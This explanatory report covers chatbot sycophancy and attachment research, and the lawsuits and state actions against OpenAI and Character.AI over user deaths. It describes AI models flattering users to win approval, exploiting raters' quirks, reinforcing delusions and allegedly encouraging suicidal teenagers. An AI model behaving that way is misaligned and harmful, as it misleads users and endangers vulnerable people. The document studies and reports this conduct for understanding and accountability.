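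*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral chatbot, and found smaller effects. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Participants generally preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but flattery narrowed that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral chatbot. The flattered participants were also less satisfied with their real-world social contact, at 5.51 against 5.70. Each effect is about 0.2 standard deviations, so a typical person in the higher-scoring group would score above roughly 58% of the other group. The flattered participants spent as much time with other people as before.

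In another experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one flattering conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more. This is a reason to doubt that flattery alone produced all of the earlier effect, but it doesn't contradict the finding about apologies, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right.

When 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. This raises a concern about OpenAI's plan to let users pick a personality, since many may pick a flattering one.

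### Attachment and dependence

Emotional reliance is a separate matter, because a chatbot can become important to someone without telling them anything false. The best-known trial is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The trial assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks, by text or in one of two voices, and on personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

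People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The preregistered questions in OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), were about voices and topics, which the researchers did assign. The voices were associated with slightly lower dependence than text, with coefficients of −0.07 and −0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. However, the researchers adjusted for time spent, and the voices themselves made people talk longer, which makes this comparison harder to interpret.

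Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly, on average, over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season might explain both declines, since everyone in the trial used a chatbot. They published a month before the April 2025 update, so the trial did not test the version of GPT-4o that became notorious.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled the chatbot's behavior much more tightly. Working at Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute, they found a direction in a Llama model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, through simulated emotion, for example, or talk about itself. They could then adjust the trait like a dose:

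new activity = original activity + λ × v

Here v is the direction and λ is the dose, from −1 for a cold and formal model to +1 for a very warm one. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked with one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap shrank to 4 points. The warm models also left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. Four weeks of use had no detectable benefit for psychological or social health.

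A developer who collects ratings after one short chat will overestimate how much people value a warm chatbot a month later. This finding is one of the few pieces of direct evidence that short-term approval can be a misleading training signal even when nobody lies to the user. Attachment also peaked at moderate doses, and the team estimated that the median model of 2025 already had a dose of 0.28.

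Chatbots may displace conversations between people even when they neither flatter nor befriend their users. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the others for one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and increased the number of people participants met in person. It had no significant effect on mood or broader well-being. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead.

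Trials like these take weeks. *DarkBench* (2025) is a faster test of the product itself. It looks for dark patterns, a software design term for features that steer people against their own interests. It defines six such patterns and uses 660 prompts meant to provoke them. People wrote some of the prompts, and a language model wrote the rest in the same style. Fourteen models answered the prompts, other models judged whether each reply contained the targeted pattern, and human reviewers checked samples. A company could run such a test before every release. But because the prompts are designed to provoke bad behavior, the scores do not measure how often ordinary users encounter it or whether it harms them.

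### How far training helps, and whether flattery returns

Developers can make a model more sycophantic without meaning to. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compares original models with versions trained to be warmer. The researchers asked each question twice, once plainly and once with a wrong belief attached, and measured how much the wrong belief raised the error rate. Questions that a model got wrong both times don't affect this increase, so a model doesn't count as sycophantic just because it lacks knowledge.

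*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested models on medical questions and found that GPT-OSS-120B gave in to the user in only 0.4% of multi-turn responses, while a DeepSeek model did so in 14.1%. The models differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but the size of the gap suggests that developers have a good deal of control over how often a model gives in.

The evidence is less settled on whether sycophancy is more common in long conversations. In the medical tests, the rate was 7.0% in exchanges of several turns and 2.5% for single questions. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), on models that also process images, reports more sycophancy in single-turn tests on every dataset but one. For one Grok model, the odds of a sycophantic response were about 41 times as high in single-turn tests as in multi-turn ones.

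What a conversation reveals may affect flattery more than its length does. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a long analytical text before a question slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, while a conversation that revealed someone's personality increased it, even when that person was not the user asking the question. On this evidence, Microsoft's cap on the number of turns in Bing was at best a rough remedy for flattery, and a chatbot that remembers its users could flatter them in the first reply of a new chat.

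Researchers also disagree about what to count. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes an earlier benchmark for treating every changed answer as sycophancy, since a user sometimes has a good argument. Most earlier tests were short, but *SPINE* (2026) extends the pressure to 25 turns and bases each challenge on the model's last reply. *FIGS* considers this closer to a cross-examination than to a normal chat. Even 25 turns might be one evening with a companion chatbot that someone has used for months. Such tests can't show that a model that avoids flattery in the laboratory will still avoid it after a user has confided in it for six months.

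### Alignment problem or product defect?

OpenAI did not want GPT-4o to flatter people, so the April update was an alignment failure in the broad sense that the model departed from its developer's intentions. But a companion chatbot that keeps a lonely user talking may be doing what its maker wants, in which case the conflict is between the company and its customer. Better control over models could even make things worse, because a company could use the same steering method that let scientists reduce a model's warmth to increase it.

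The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites the experiments on apologies to argue that sycophancy should be treated as a psychosocial safety concern "rather than a technical alignment problem". But Cheng and colleagues themselves want both regulators to consider audits before release and developers to train models for more than users' immediate satisfaction.

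There is a good case that ordinary testing can remove flattery. Tests for it exist, some models show very little flattery on them, and a few of OpenAI's testers sensed something wrong with GPT-4o before its release. If OpenAI had set a maximum rate of flattery and refused to launch any model above it, it would probably have stopped the April update without needing a new theory of alignment.

Flattery may be a deeper problem on questions that raters cannot judge well. In another part of the misconception experiment, Sharma and colleagues started with a model instructed to flatter, drew 4,096 answers to each misconception and had a scorer pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's preference model picked a flattering answer about 75% of the time. An ideal scorer that always preferred the truth reduced that to about 25%, so a better scorer would fix much of the problem. A company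 can build one for known misconceptions, because somebody knows the right answer. But it has no answer key for a difficult medical judgment or a new proof that its raters can't follow, and people will increasingly bring such questions to stronger models.

This is why sycophancy interests people who worry about future systems, and why a test suite does not fully address their concern. However, their best evidence comes from 2023 models and a dataset that its creators called a proof of concept. The public failures were mostly easier to detect, since an outsider could see that Bing was wrong about the year and that GPT-4o was gushing. Grants for research on how to judge answers beyond the raters' own knowledge would have addressed the harder problem, but they would have done little for someone already attached to a companion chatbot. Longer trials and different product goals look more useful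 for that person.

### Why no trial can explain a death

Experiments like these cannot establish whether a chatbot caused a particular death, because they compare group averages and suicide is too rare. Suppose, for illustration, that using a chatbot doubled a person's yearly risk of suicide from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. A year-long trial with 1,000 people in each group would expect 0.1 deaths among those without the chatbot and 0.2 among those with it, too small a difference to detect. The average effect can therefore be near zero even if a chatbot seriously harms a few people. Even a proven average effect would not show that a particular person who died would have lived without the chatbot.

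Researchers have the most reason to exclude the people at greatest risk, since no ethics board would let them assign a suicidal 16-year-old to a flattering chatbot. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts to spare participants distress. Participants were 38 years old on average in their experiments and nearly 40 in the MIT and OpenAI trial, and none of these trials set out to study teenagers.

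Studies of real conversations come closer to such cases but lack random assignment. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, cites evidence that conversations tend to go on longer when a chatbot endorses a user's delusions. The endorsement may keep the person talking, or people with firmly held delusions may both talk longer and draw more endorsement. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, separates risks that researchers have observed, such as unsafe replies and reliance among some heavy users, from those they infer from companies' incentives. It treats the inferred risks as hypotheses to test rather than established harms to the population.

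Whether a chatbot contributed to one person's death depends on that person's history, what the chatbot wrote and what else was happening at the time. Chat logs, medical records and testimony can provide evidence about all three, and families have had to go to court to obtain much of it.

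## What the families' lawsuits show

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the death of her son Sewell Setzer III, and Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. Dozens of other plaintiffs have followed. Neither case has reached a verdict. Garcia's settled, and the Raines' was still pending in December 2026, so the public record consists mostly of allegations and denials, plus one long ruling on which of Garcia's claims could go forward.

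### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Judge Anne Conway signed that ruling on May 20, 2025, and the court filed it the next day. She had to treat Garcia's factual allegations as true because the companies were asking her to dismiss the case before anyone had tested the evidence (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2025). The order therefore gives Garcia's version of the facts, and Conway made no finding that a chatbot caused the death.

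According to Garcia, Sewell was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, then rated for ages 12 and up, in April 2023. He talked mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, sometimes in romantic or sexual conversations. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. He quit his basketball team and began seeing a therapist, who did not know about the app and suspected social media was the problem. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the character what would happen if he came home "right now". The reply encouraged him to, and he died soon afterwards.

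Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Her claims included product liability, negligence, deceptive business practices and wrongful death. The founders had earlier built a language model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left to start Character.AI, and Google later supplied the company's computing power. Conway let Garcia argue both that Google had provided a component of a defective product and that it had knowingly helped to put that product on the market. On the second point, Garcia relied on allegations that Google employees had studied the dangers its models posed to users. Internal safety research can thus become evidence against the company that paid for it, so lawsuits may discourage such research instead of encouraging it.

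Character.AI's main defense was the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, an article from the Washington think tank AEI, quotes the company's argument that courts had consistently dismissed suits over harmful speech, even speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. Because a chatbot has no constitutional rights, Character.AI relied on its users' right to receive what the chatbot writes.

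Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller do for young men whom a state had barred from buying beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Character.AI had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that courts protect games because they communicate ideas, and that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model do the same. She drew on an opinion about social-media platforms in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that a platform makes an expressive choice when it programs software to remove a particular viewpoint, but perhaps not when it leaves the decision to an AI model.

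Free-speech advocates objected strongly to the ruling. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argued that it was mistaken, and the free-speech group FIRE's page on the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's analysis cursory. Character.AI asked for an immediate appeal, and two digital-rights groups, CDT and EFF, supported the request in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The critics have a good argument, because the right to receive speech exists for the reader's sake, and a reader can value a text whatever produced it. But Conway left the question open, and Character.AI could have raised it again with more evidence.

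The judge also had to decide whether Character.AI was a product. Under strict product liability, an injured person can win by showing that a product was defective, without proving that its maker was careless. Courts have usually refused to treat words and ideas as products, and earlier suits over violent video games failed partly for that reason.

Conway separated the app's design from the ideas in its conversations. Garcia's complaints about sexual messages and remarks about suicide concerned those ideas. Her complaints about design were that the app did not check ages, gave users no way to filter out indecent material, and had characters imitate human habits such as stuttering and pausing to type. Conway let the product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned design. One case she cited was a Florida car-crash suit in which a trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product because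 the plaintiff blamed the app itself for distracting the driver.

That distinction is harder to draw for a chatbot. The Lyft driver's distraction had nothing to do with any idea in the app, whereas a chatbot's words come directly from how its developer trained and instructed it, so almost any complaint about what it wrote can be recast as a complaint about its design. Conway partly took this approach when she reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. If other courts follow her, the old exception for words and ideas will give chatbot makers little protection. If they read her distinction narrowly, families may be left with only claims about age checks and missing filters.

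Conway dismissed outright only the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia, since they had not aimed their conduct at her. The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, predicted the ruling would bring more lawsuits, though he thought early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. Character.AI and Google settled Garcia's case and others in January 2026. No jury weighed her evidence, and Conway's reasoning does not bind other courts.

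### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and soon began to discuss suicidal thoughts with it. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged those thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI could have cut off such conversations. They say the company already did this when users requested copyrighted material and chose not to do it for self-harm.

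The Raines' *Complaint* (2025) is against several OpenAI companies, Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors. It lists seven claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, with each allegation pleaded under both strict liability and negligence. The others are wrongful death, a "survival action" for claims that Adam could have brought had he lived, and a violation of California's law against unfair business practices.

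OpenAI published plans for better safeguards on the day the Raines sued. In its formal answer that November, it denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and blamed Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of the product, as Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The company pointed out that its terms prohibit users from seeking advice about suicide, and argued that the Raines had quoted Adam's chats selectively. The full logs are under seal, so outsiders cannot judge whether the quotations are fair.

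Here is roughly what the main claims require, and how OpenAI has responded:

| Claim | What the Raines must prove | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | ChatGPT is a product, and an unsafe design contributed to Adam's death | ChatGPT is a service, and Adam misused it |
| Failure to warn | OpenAI did not warn of a danger it knew or should have known about, and a warning would have made a difference | Its terms prohibited this use and told users not to rely on ChatGPT alone |
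| Negligence | OpenAI owed Adam reasonable care and failed to take it, which contributed to his death | Misuse and other circumstances caused the death |
| Wrongful death | One of these wrongs caused the death, and his parents suffered a loss | The same dispute about cause |

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that the Raines argue ChatGPT's design was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. This argument is clearly strong when a family thought their son was using a homework helper. According to the same article, it is doubtful that strict liability will apply, because courts have typically viewed software as a service.

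SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* takes the opposite view of social media. It argues that services usually involve individual work for a particular customer, while a platform is mass-produced and reaches billions of users at once. ChatGPT fits both descriptions, since OpenAI trains one model for everybody and the model writes a different answer for each person. If the court decides that ChatGPT is a service, the Raines could lose their strict-liability claims but still pursue negligence. They would then have to show that OpenAI acted carelessly, which makes the company's internal testing and pre-release decisions more important.

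The misuse defense depends largely on what OpenAI could have foreseen. A rule against asking about suicide suggests the company expected some users to ask. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, said Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI can reply that it set a clear limit and Adam ignored it, but a jury may not expect a 16-year-old in distress to obey the terms of service.

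A warning claim requires evidence about what the family would have done if warned. In Garcia's case, Conway explained that under Florida law such a claim fails if the plaintiff did not read the warning label or already knew the danger. Garcia had said that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the risk, and that statement was enough at that stage. At trial, the Raines would have to persuade a jury of something similar, and OpenAI could question whether they or Adam would have noticed a warning.

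Negligence also raises the question of whether a company has any duty to prevent a user's suicide. Florida law normally imposes such a duty only on someone with custody of the person, such as a hospital. Conway instead based the duty on the allegation that, by releasing Character.AI, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk they could control. A California judge might or might not agree. Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that OpenAI, in suits over a mass shooting in Canada, has rejected a comparison with psychotherapists, who must warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats.

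### The dispute about cause

OpenAI claims that Adam told ChatGPT he had first had suicidal thoughts at 11, years before he used it. It says he also wrote that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help and that a higher dose of his medication had made him worse. If that is accurate, he was at risk before he used the chatbot. But the same messages could hurt OpenAI's case, because they would mean that ChatGPT received repeated signs of danger and continued the conversation.

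In California, a plaintiff generally has to prove only that a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so the Raines don't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause. A jury would still have to imagine what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had ended those conversations or directed him firmly to a person who could help.

The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, say he had no history of mental illness. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT drew him from Stoic philosophy toward darker ideas over three months, and that 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life. If their account is accurate, OpenAI would find it harder to blame an existing illness. The family's complaint that nobody alerted them also depends less on whether ChatGPT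 caused his despair than on whether a warning could have saved him.

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court and his estate sued in federal court, both alleging that ChatGPT had fed Soelberg's delusions. OpenAI tried to have the federal case thrown out as a duplicate. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. He reasoned that whether GPT-4o encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide.

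### Why complaints single out GPT-4o

Several complaints specifically blame GPT-4o. The parents of Zane Shamblin, 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's review of such claims. A woman who sued in April 2026 alleges that her former boyfriend used the model to write false clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her family and clients. She says GPT-4o let him write them faster and in greater volume than he otherwise could have, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026).

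Plaintiffs have a legal advantage when they blame the model's general behavior rather than a single reply. If they complain about one terrible reply, the developer can answer that words are not products. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they believe, is easier to present as a design flaw because it runs through many conversations and is influenced by the developer's training. The coordinated complaints against OpenAI allege this sort of pattern as a product defect. Plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

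OpenAI's admission that its April 2025 update made GPT-4o too flattering helps the plaintiffs somewhat, but it can't settle the Raine or Soelberg case. Adam Raine died about two weeks before the update came out, and Soelberg died more than three months after OpenAI began to withdraw it. Plaintiffs need evidence that the ordinary versions of GPT-4o were also dangerously sycophantic.

The families may be able to get internal test results through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. They could also cite experiments in which some models gave in to users far less often than others, to argue that OpenAI could have built a safer model. On their own, these experiments would be fairly weak evidence because they were not about suicidal teenagers.

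### How many private suits there are

The best count for late 2026 is 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, reported by Focal News, a small local outlet, in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The number has grown quickly since the end of January, when a judge agreed to coordinate the first group, which included the Raines' suit. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 cases in that group, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13. By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

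One judge, now Ethan Schulman, is handling the coordinated suits so that the parties can share documents and argue common legal points once. Each family must still prove its own case. On December 1, 2026, the two sides still disputed whether ChatGPT is a product, and Swift had warned in July that the litigation could last for years.

The total is higher than 33 because that figure excludes suits in federal court. Those include the one from Soelberg's estate, three over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University and at least two over the Canadian shooting. If all of these were still open, at least 39 private suits over deaths or injuries were pending against OpenAI. That minimum leaves out suits against other companies, the eight brought by states in October, and cases about other harms, such as a proposed class action that month over children's data. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at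 OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted five new private complaints in a single week.

The newer cases also go beyond suicide. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him; prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence. Field's (2026) *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that in the Florida shooting suits, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information. The company asked again for dismissal in November, after the plaintiffs amended their complaints. A ruling that ChatGPT is not a product could weaken the suicide cases too, although a Florida federal judge's decision would not bind the court in San Francisco.

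### What a court can award

Most of these plaintiffs want damages to compensate them for their losses. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides from George Mason University, notes that courts in some product cases have also awarded punitive damages to punish especially bad conduct. Both kinds of award normally go to the plaintiffs and their lawyers. A large verdict could lead a company to spend more on safety, but a family could spend its award however it liked.

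A court can also order a company to do something. In the stalking case, a judge told OpenAI to keep the former boyfriend's account locked for about three weeks, until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Garcia wanted much broader changes to how Character.AI's chatbots work. The Habibs want children's access to ChatGPT restricted until an independent party has verified that it is safe. This demand comes closest to research, since somebody would have to work out how to verify safety. But the money would pay for checks on one product, and the company could avoid the checks by keeping children out.

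In an ordinary tort case, the judge resolves a dispute between the parties, and any remedy has to address the wrong that the plaintiff proved. Deciding whether alignment research deserves funding isn't part of that process. A family whose son died after talking to a chatbot can claim for that loss, but ordinarily not for the cost of research into why language models flatter people, even if the findings would prevent other deaths.

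A settlement is more flexible because the parties can agree to terms that no judge would impose. In a privacy class action over Facebook's Beacon advertising program, for example, most of a $9.5 million settlement approved in 2010 went to creating a foundation for education about online privacy. A foundation was attractive because there was too little money to pay millions of users individually, a problem that a bereaved family does not have. Nothing made public about the January 2026 settlements with Character.AI and Google indicates similar funding for research or education, though private terms could include some.

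## What state attorneys general asked for

A bereaved family has to show how a chatbot contributed to one death, but a state attorney general can sue on behalf of everyone in the state, even if no one there has died. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, cited incidents across the country and a concern that technology was outpacing consumer protection as his reasons for suing OpenAI, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). He said no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit.

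By December 2026, at least 12 states had sued OpenAI and one had sued Character.AI. The attorneys general had first sent letters, and in one they cited alignment research to explain chatbot flattery. They therefore knew of that research and could have asked the companies to pay for more of it.

### From letters to lawsuits

On August 25, 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to 12 AI companies about chatbots that had sexually inappropriate conversations with children. The Iowa Attorney General's press release *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025) cites internal Meta documents that permitted the company's chatbots to act out romances with children as young as eight.

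The December 9 letter was much broader. *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (Pennsylvania Attorney General, 2025) lists signatories from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. They added Character.AI to the recipients and wrote about adults as well as children. The harms they listed included the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, the Connecticut murder-suicide, the death of a 76-year-old in New Jersey, and hospitalizations for psychosis. They asked the companies to commit to 16 changes by January 16, 2026.

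Kentucky, one of the signatories, sued Character.AI that January, and Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1. On June 12 a group of 42 states led by New York sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. Their investigation covers a wide range of safety and privacy issues, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The federal government moved more cautiously. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into companion chatbots, opened in September 2025, collects information and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

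On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where members had submitted more than 150 bills, most of which had not received a committee vote. He also complained that many in Congress seemed unwilling to restrain AI companies (High Plains Public Radio, *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts*, 2026). Texas sued later that month, California on November 16 and Oregon the next day.

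Seven of the 12 states suing OpenAI had signed the December letter. Republicans brought seven of the eight October suits, which Newsroom America thought made the issue look partisan, but the attorneys general of Arizona, California and Oregon are Democrats.

Fewer offices probably reached their conclusions independently than the number of suits suggests. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes Iowa as writing that minors had become addicted to "a tool that feigns human compassion to collect their data". Texas's announcement, in The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), uses nearly the same words, with "fakes" for "feigns". Common Dreams also attributes a warning of "civilizational collapse" to West Virginia's complaint, while *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes it to Idaho's. Both could be right if the states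 worked from a common draft.

### How the December letter used alignment research

In a footnote to the December letter, the state attorneys general (2025) defined sycophancy as what happens when a model "single-mindedly pursues human approval", perhaps by exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators". This is close to Cotra's 2021 description of "Sycophants", although they did not cite her. The rest of the definition, about validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions, follows OpenAI's post-mortem on GPT-4o almost word for word.

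The attorneys general blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, writing that it "is known to encourage" answers that match users' beliefs over truthful ones. They cited *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* for this claim, and OpenAI's post-mortem to show that giving too much weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can make the problem worse.

That is a fair reading of OpenAI's account, but it overstates how settled the research was. Sharma and colleagues had found that people's ratings favored truthful answers as well as agreeable ones, and Yang and colleagues have since traced most of the sycophancy in three small models to earlier stages of training.

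The attorneys general cited *DarkBench* to classify sycophantic and delusional outputs as dark patterns that "subvert or impair people's autonomy". Consumer-protection agencies already pursue companies for dark patterns, such as subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel. Using the benchmark's label, the attorneys general could treat a fault in a model's training as a familiar kind of business misconduct.

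The attorneys general's definition of a "delusional output" was much looser. It covered anything false or likely to mislead the user, including replies in which a chatbot poses as human. Bing's mistake about the year and a wrong date in a history essay would both qualify. No company could promise to prevent all such outputs, so it matters that only some of the demands are limited to "harmful" ones.

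### The sixteen demands

The demands fall into seven groups:

| Type | Demand numbers | What the companies would do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 2 | Test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before release |
| Warnings | 4, 10 | Keep a warning on the screen where users type, and notify users who received harmful outputs |
| Recall | 3 | Withdraw a product if they cannot stop dangerous outputs |
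| Audits | 8 | Accept outside audits, child-safety assessments and independent evaluation before release |
| Staff rules and incentives | 1, 5, 6, 7, 13 | Write policies, train raters, keep revenue out of safety decisions, judge executives partly on safety, and protect staff who raise concerns |
| Public reporting | 9, 11, 12 | Publish incidents, response times, changes to training, data sources and test results |
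| Child and crisis safeguards | 14, 15, 16 | Block illegal outputs to children, fit conversations to a user's age, and decide when to alert parents, police or clinicians |

The attorneys general did not ask companies to fund research, internal or external, in any of their 16 demands. The closest is part of the eighth, which would let academics and civil-society groups evaluate a model before release without retaliation and publish their findings without the company's approval. Researchers would gain access they usually lack, but they would still have to find money for staff and computing.

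Part of the ninth demand could be almost as useful to them. After detecting sycophantic or delusional outputs, a company would publish the specific changes it made to its training data, fine-tuning and tests. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update lacked this sort of detail. With it, outsiders might have been able to check whether the thumbs-up reward was to blame.

Other demands fit the technology less well. One would require companies to train "all persons that provide RLHF" in their sycophancy policies. That makes sense for hired raters, but the feedback used in OpenAI's April 2025 update came from ordinary users giving thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI can hardly train millions of customers.

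In their recall demand, the attorneys general cited a checklist from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. Withdrawing a chatbot is much easier than collecting defective toasters, and OpenAI restored its old model in about 24 hours. Deciding when to withdraw one is the hard part. The attorneys general asked only for "reasonable and appropriate" tests, without naming any or setting a maximum rate of sycophancy, so a company could choose a test it expected to pass.

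The attorneys general did not ask for research funding, perhaps because they thought they already knew the cause of the problem. Someone who believes that a training method is "known" to produce flattery will ask companies to correct it and will see less need for anyone to study it. Another possible explanation is that prosecutors enforce laws and no law obliges a company to pay for research. That seems less likely, because the attorneys general also asked companies to judge their executives partly on safety, and it is hard to think of a consumer statute that requires this.

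### Why consumer law suits a prosecutor

The letter had no legal force, but its signatories warned that companies might be violating laws on defective products, warnings, children's privacy, and unfair or deceptive practices. They also cited criminal law, since many states punish encouraging another person to commit a crime. When the states began to sue, they relied mainly on the laws against deception.

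The details vary by state, but a deception claim usually requires that a company made a statement or left out a fact while selling something, that the statement or omission was likely to mislead ordinary consumers, and that it concerned something that mattered to their decisions. Many states do not require proof that a particular person relied on the statement or suffered an injury. Some penalties depend on what the company knew.

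The state can therefore compare what OpenAI told parents with what its product did. It does not have to show that ChatGPT contributed to a death, the requirement that makes family lawsuits like the Raines' suit over their son's death so difficult. Florida's *Complaint* takes this approach from the start. Its first numbered paragraph reads, in full, "Not so," and a footnote cites OpenAI's web page on parental controls.

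OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 with parental controls and what it described as stronger protections. Oregon alleges in its suit that users can easily bypass them and that the product did not alert parents when a child asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. An investigator could test the claim about alerts fairly easily, without medical testimony, by opening a teenager's account, asking about these subjects and seeing whether the parent's account received an alert.

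Arizona claims in its lawsuit that OpenAI concealed features that made ChatGPT "extraordinarily agreeable" and "uniquely sycophantic", according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. The word "uniquely" will be hard to defend, because Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in assistants from Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI. But Arizona can probably make its case without that word, since a company can deceive customers about a fault that its competitors' products share.

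OpenAI's own admissions partly support the states' case. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that Florida quotes the company's statement that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". It also mentions a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence of flattery, since many questions deserve a yes. The admission is stronger evidence, but OpenAI can answer that it published the admission itself and so was not concealing the problem. The states would then have to argue that a blog post after the event did not reach the parents who were relying on OpenAI's other claims.

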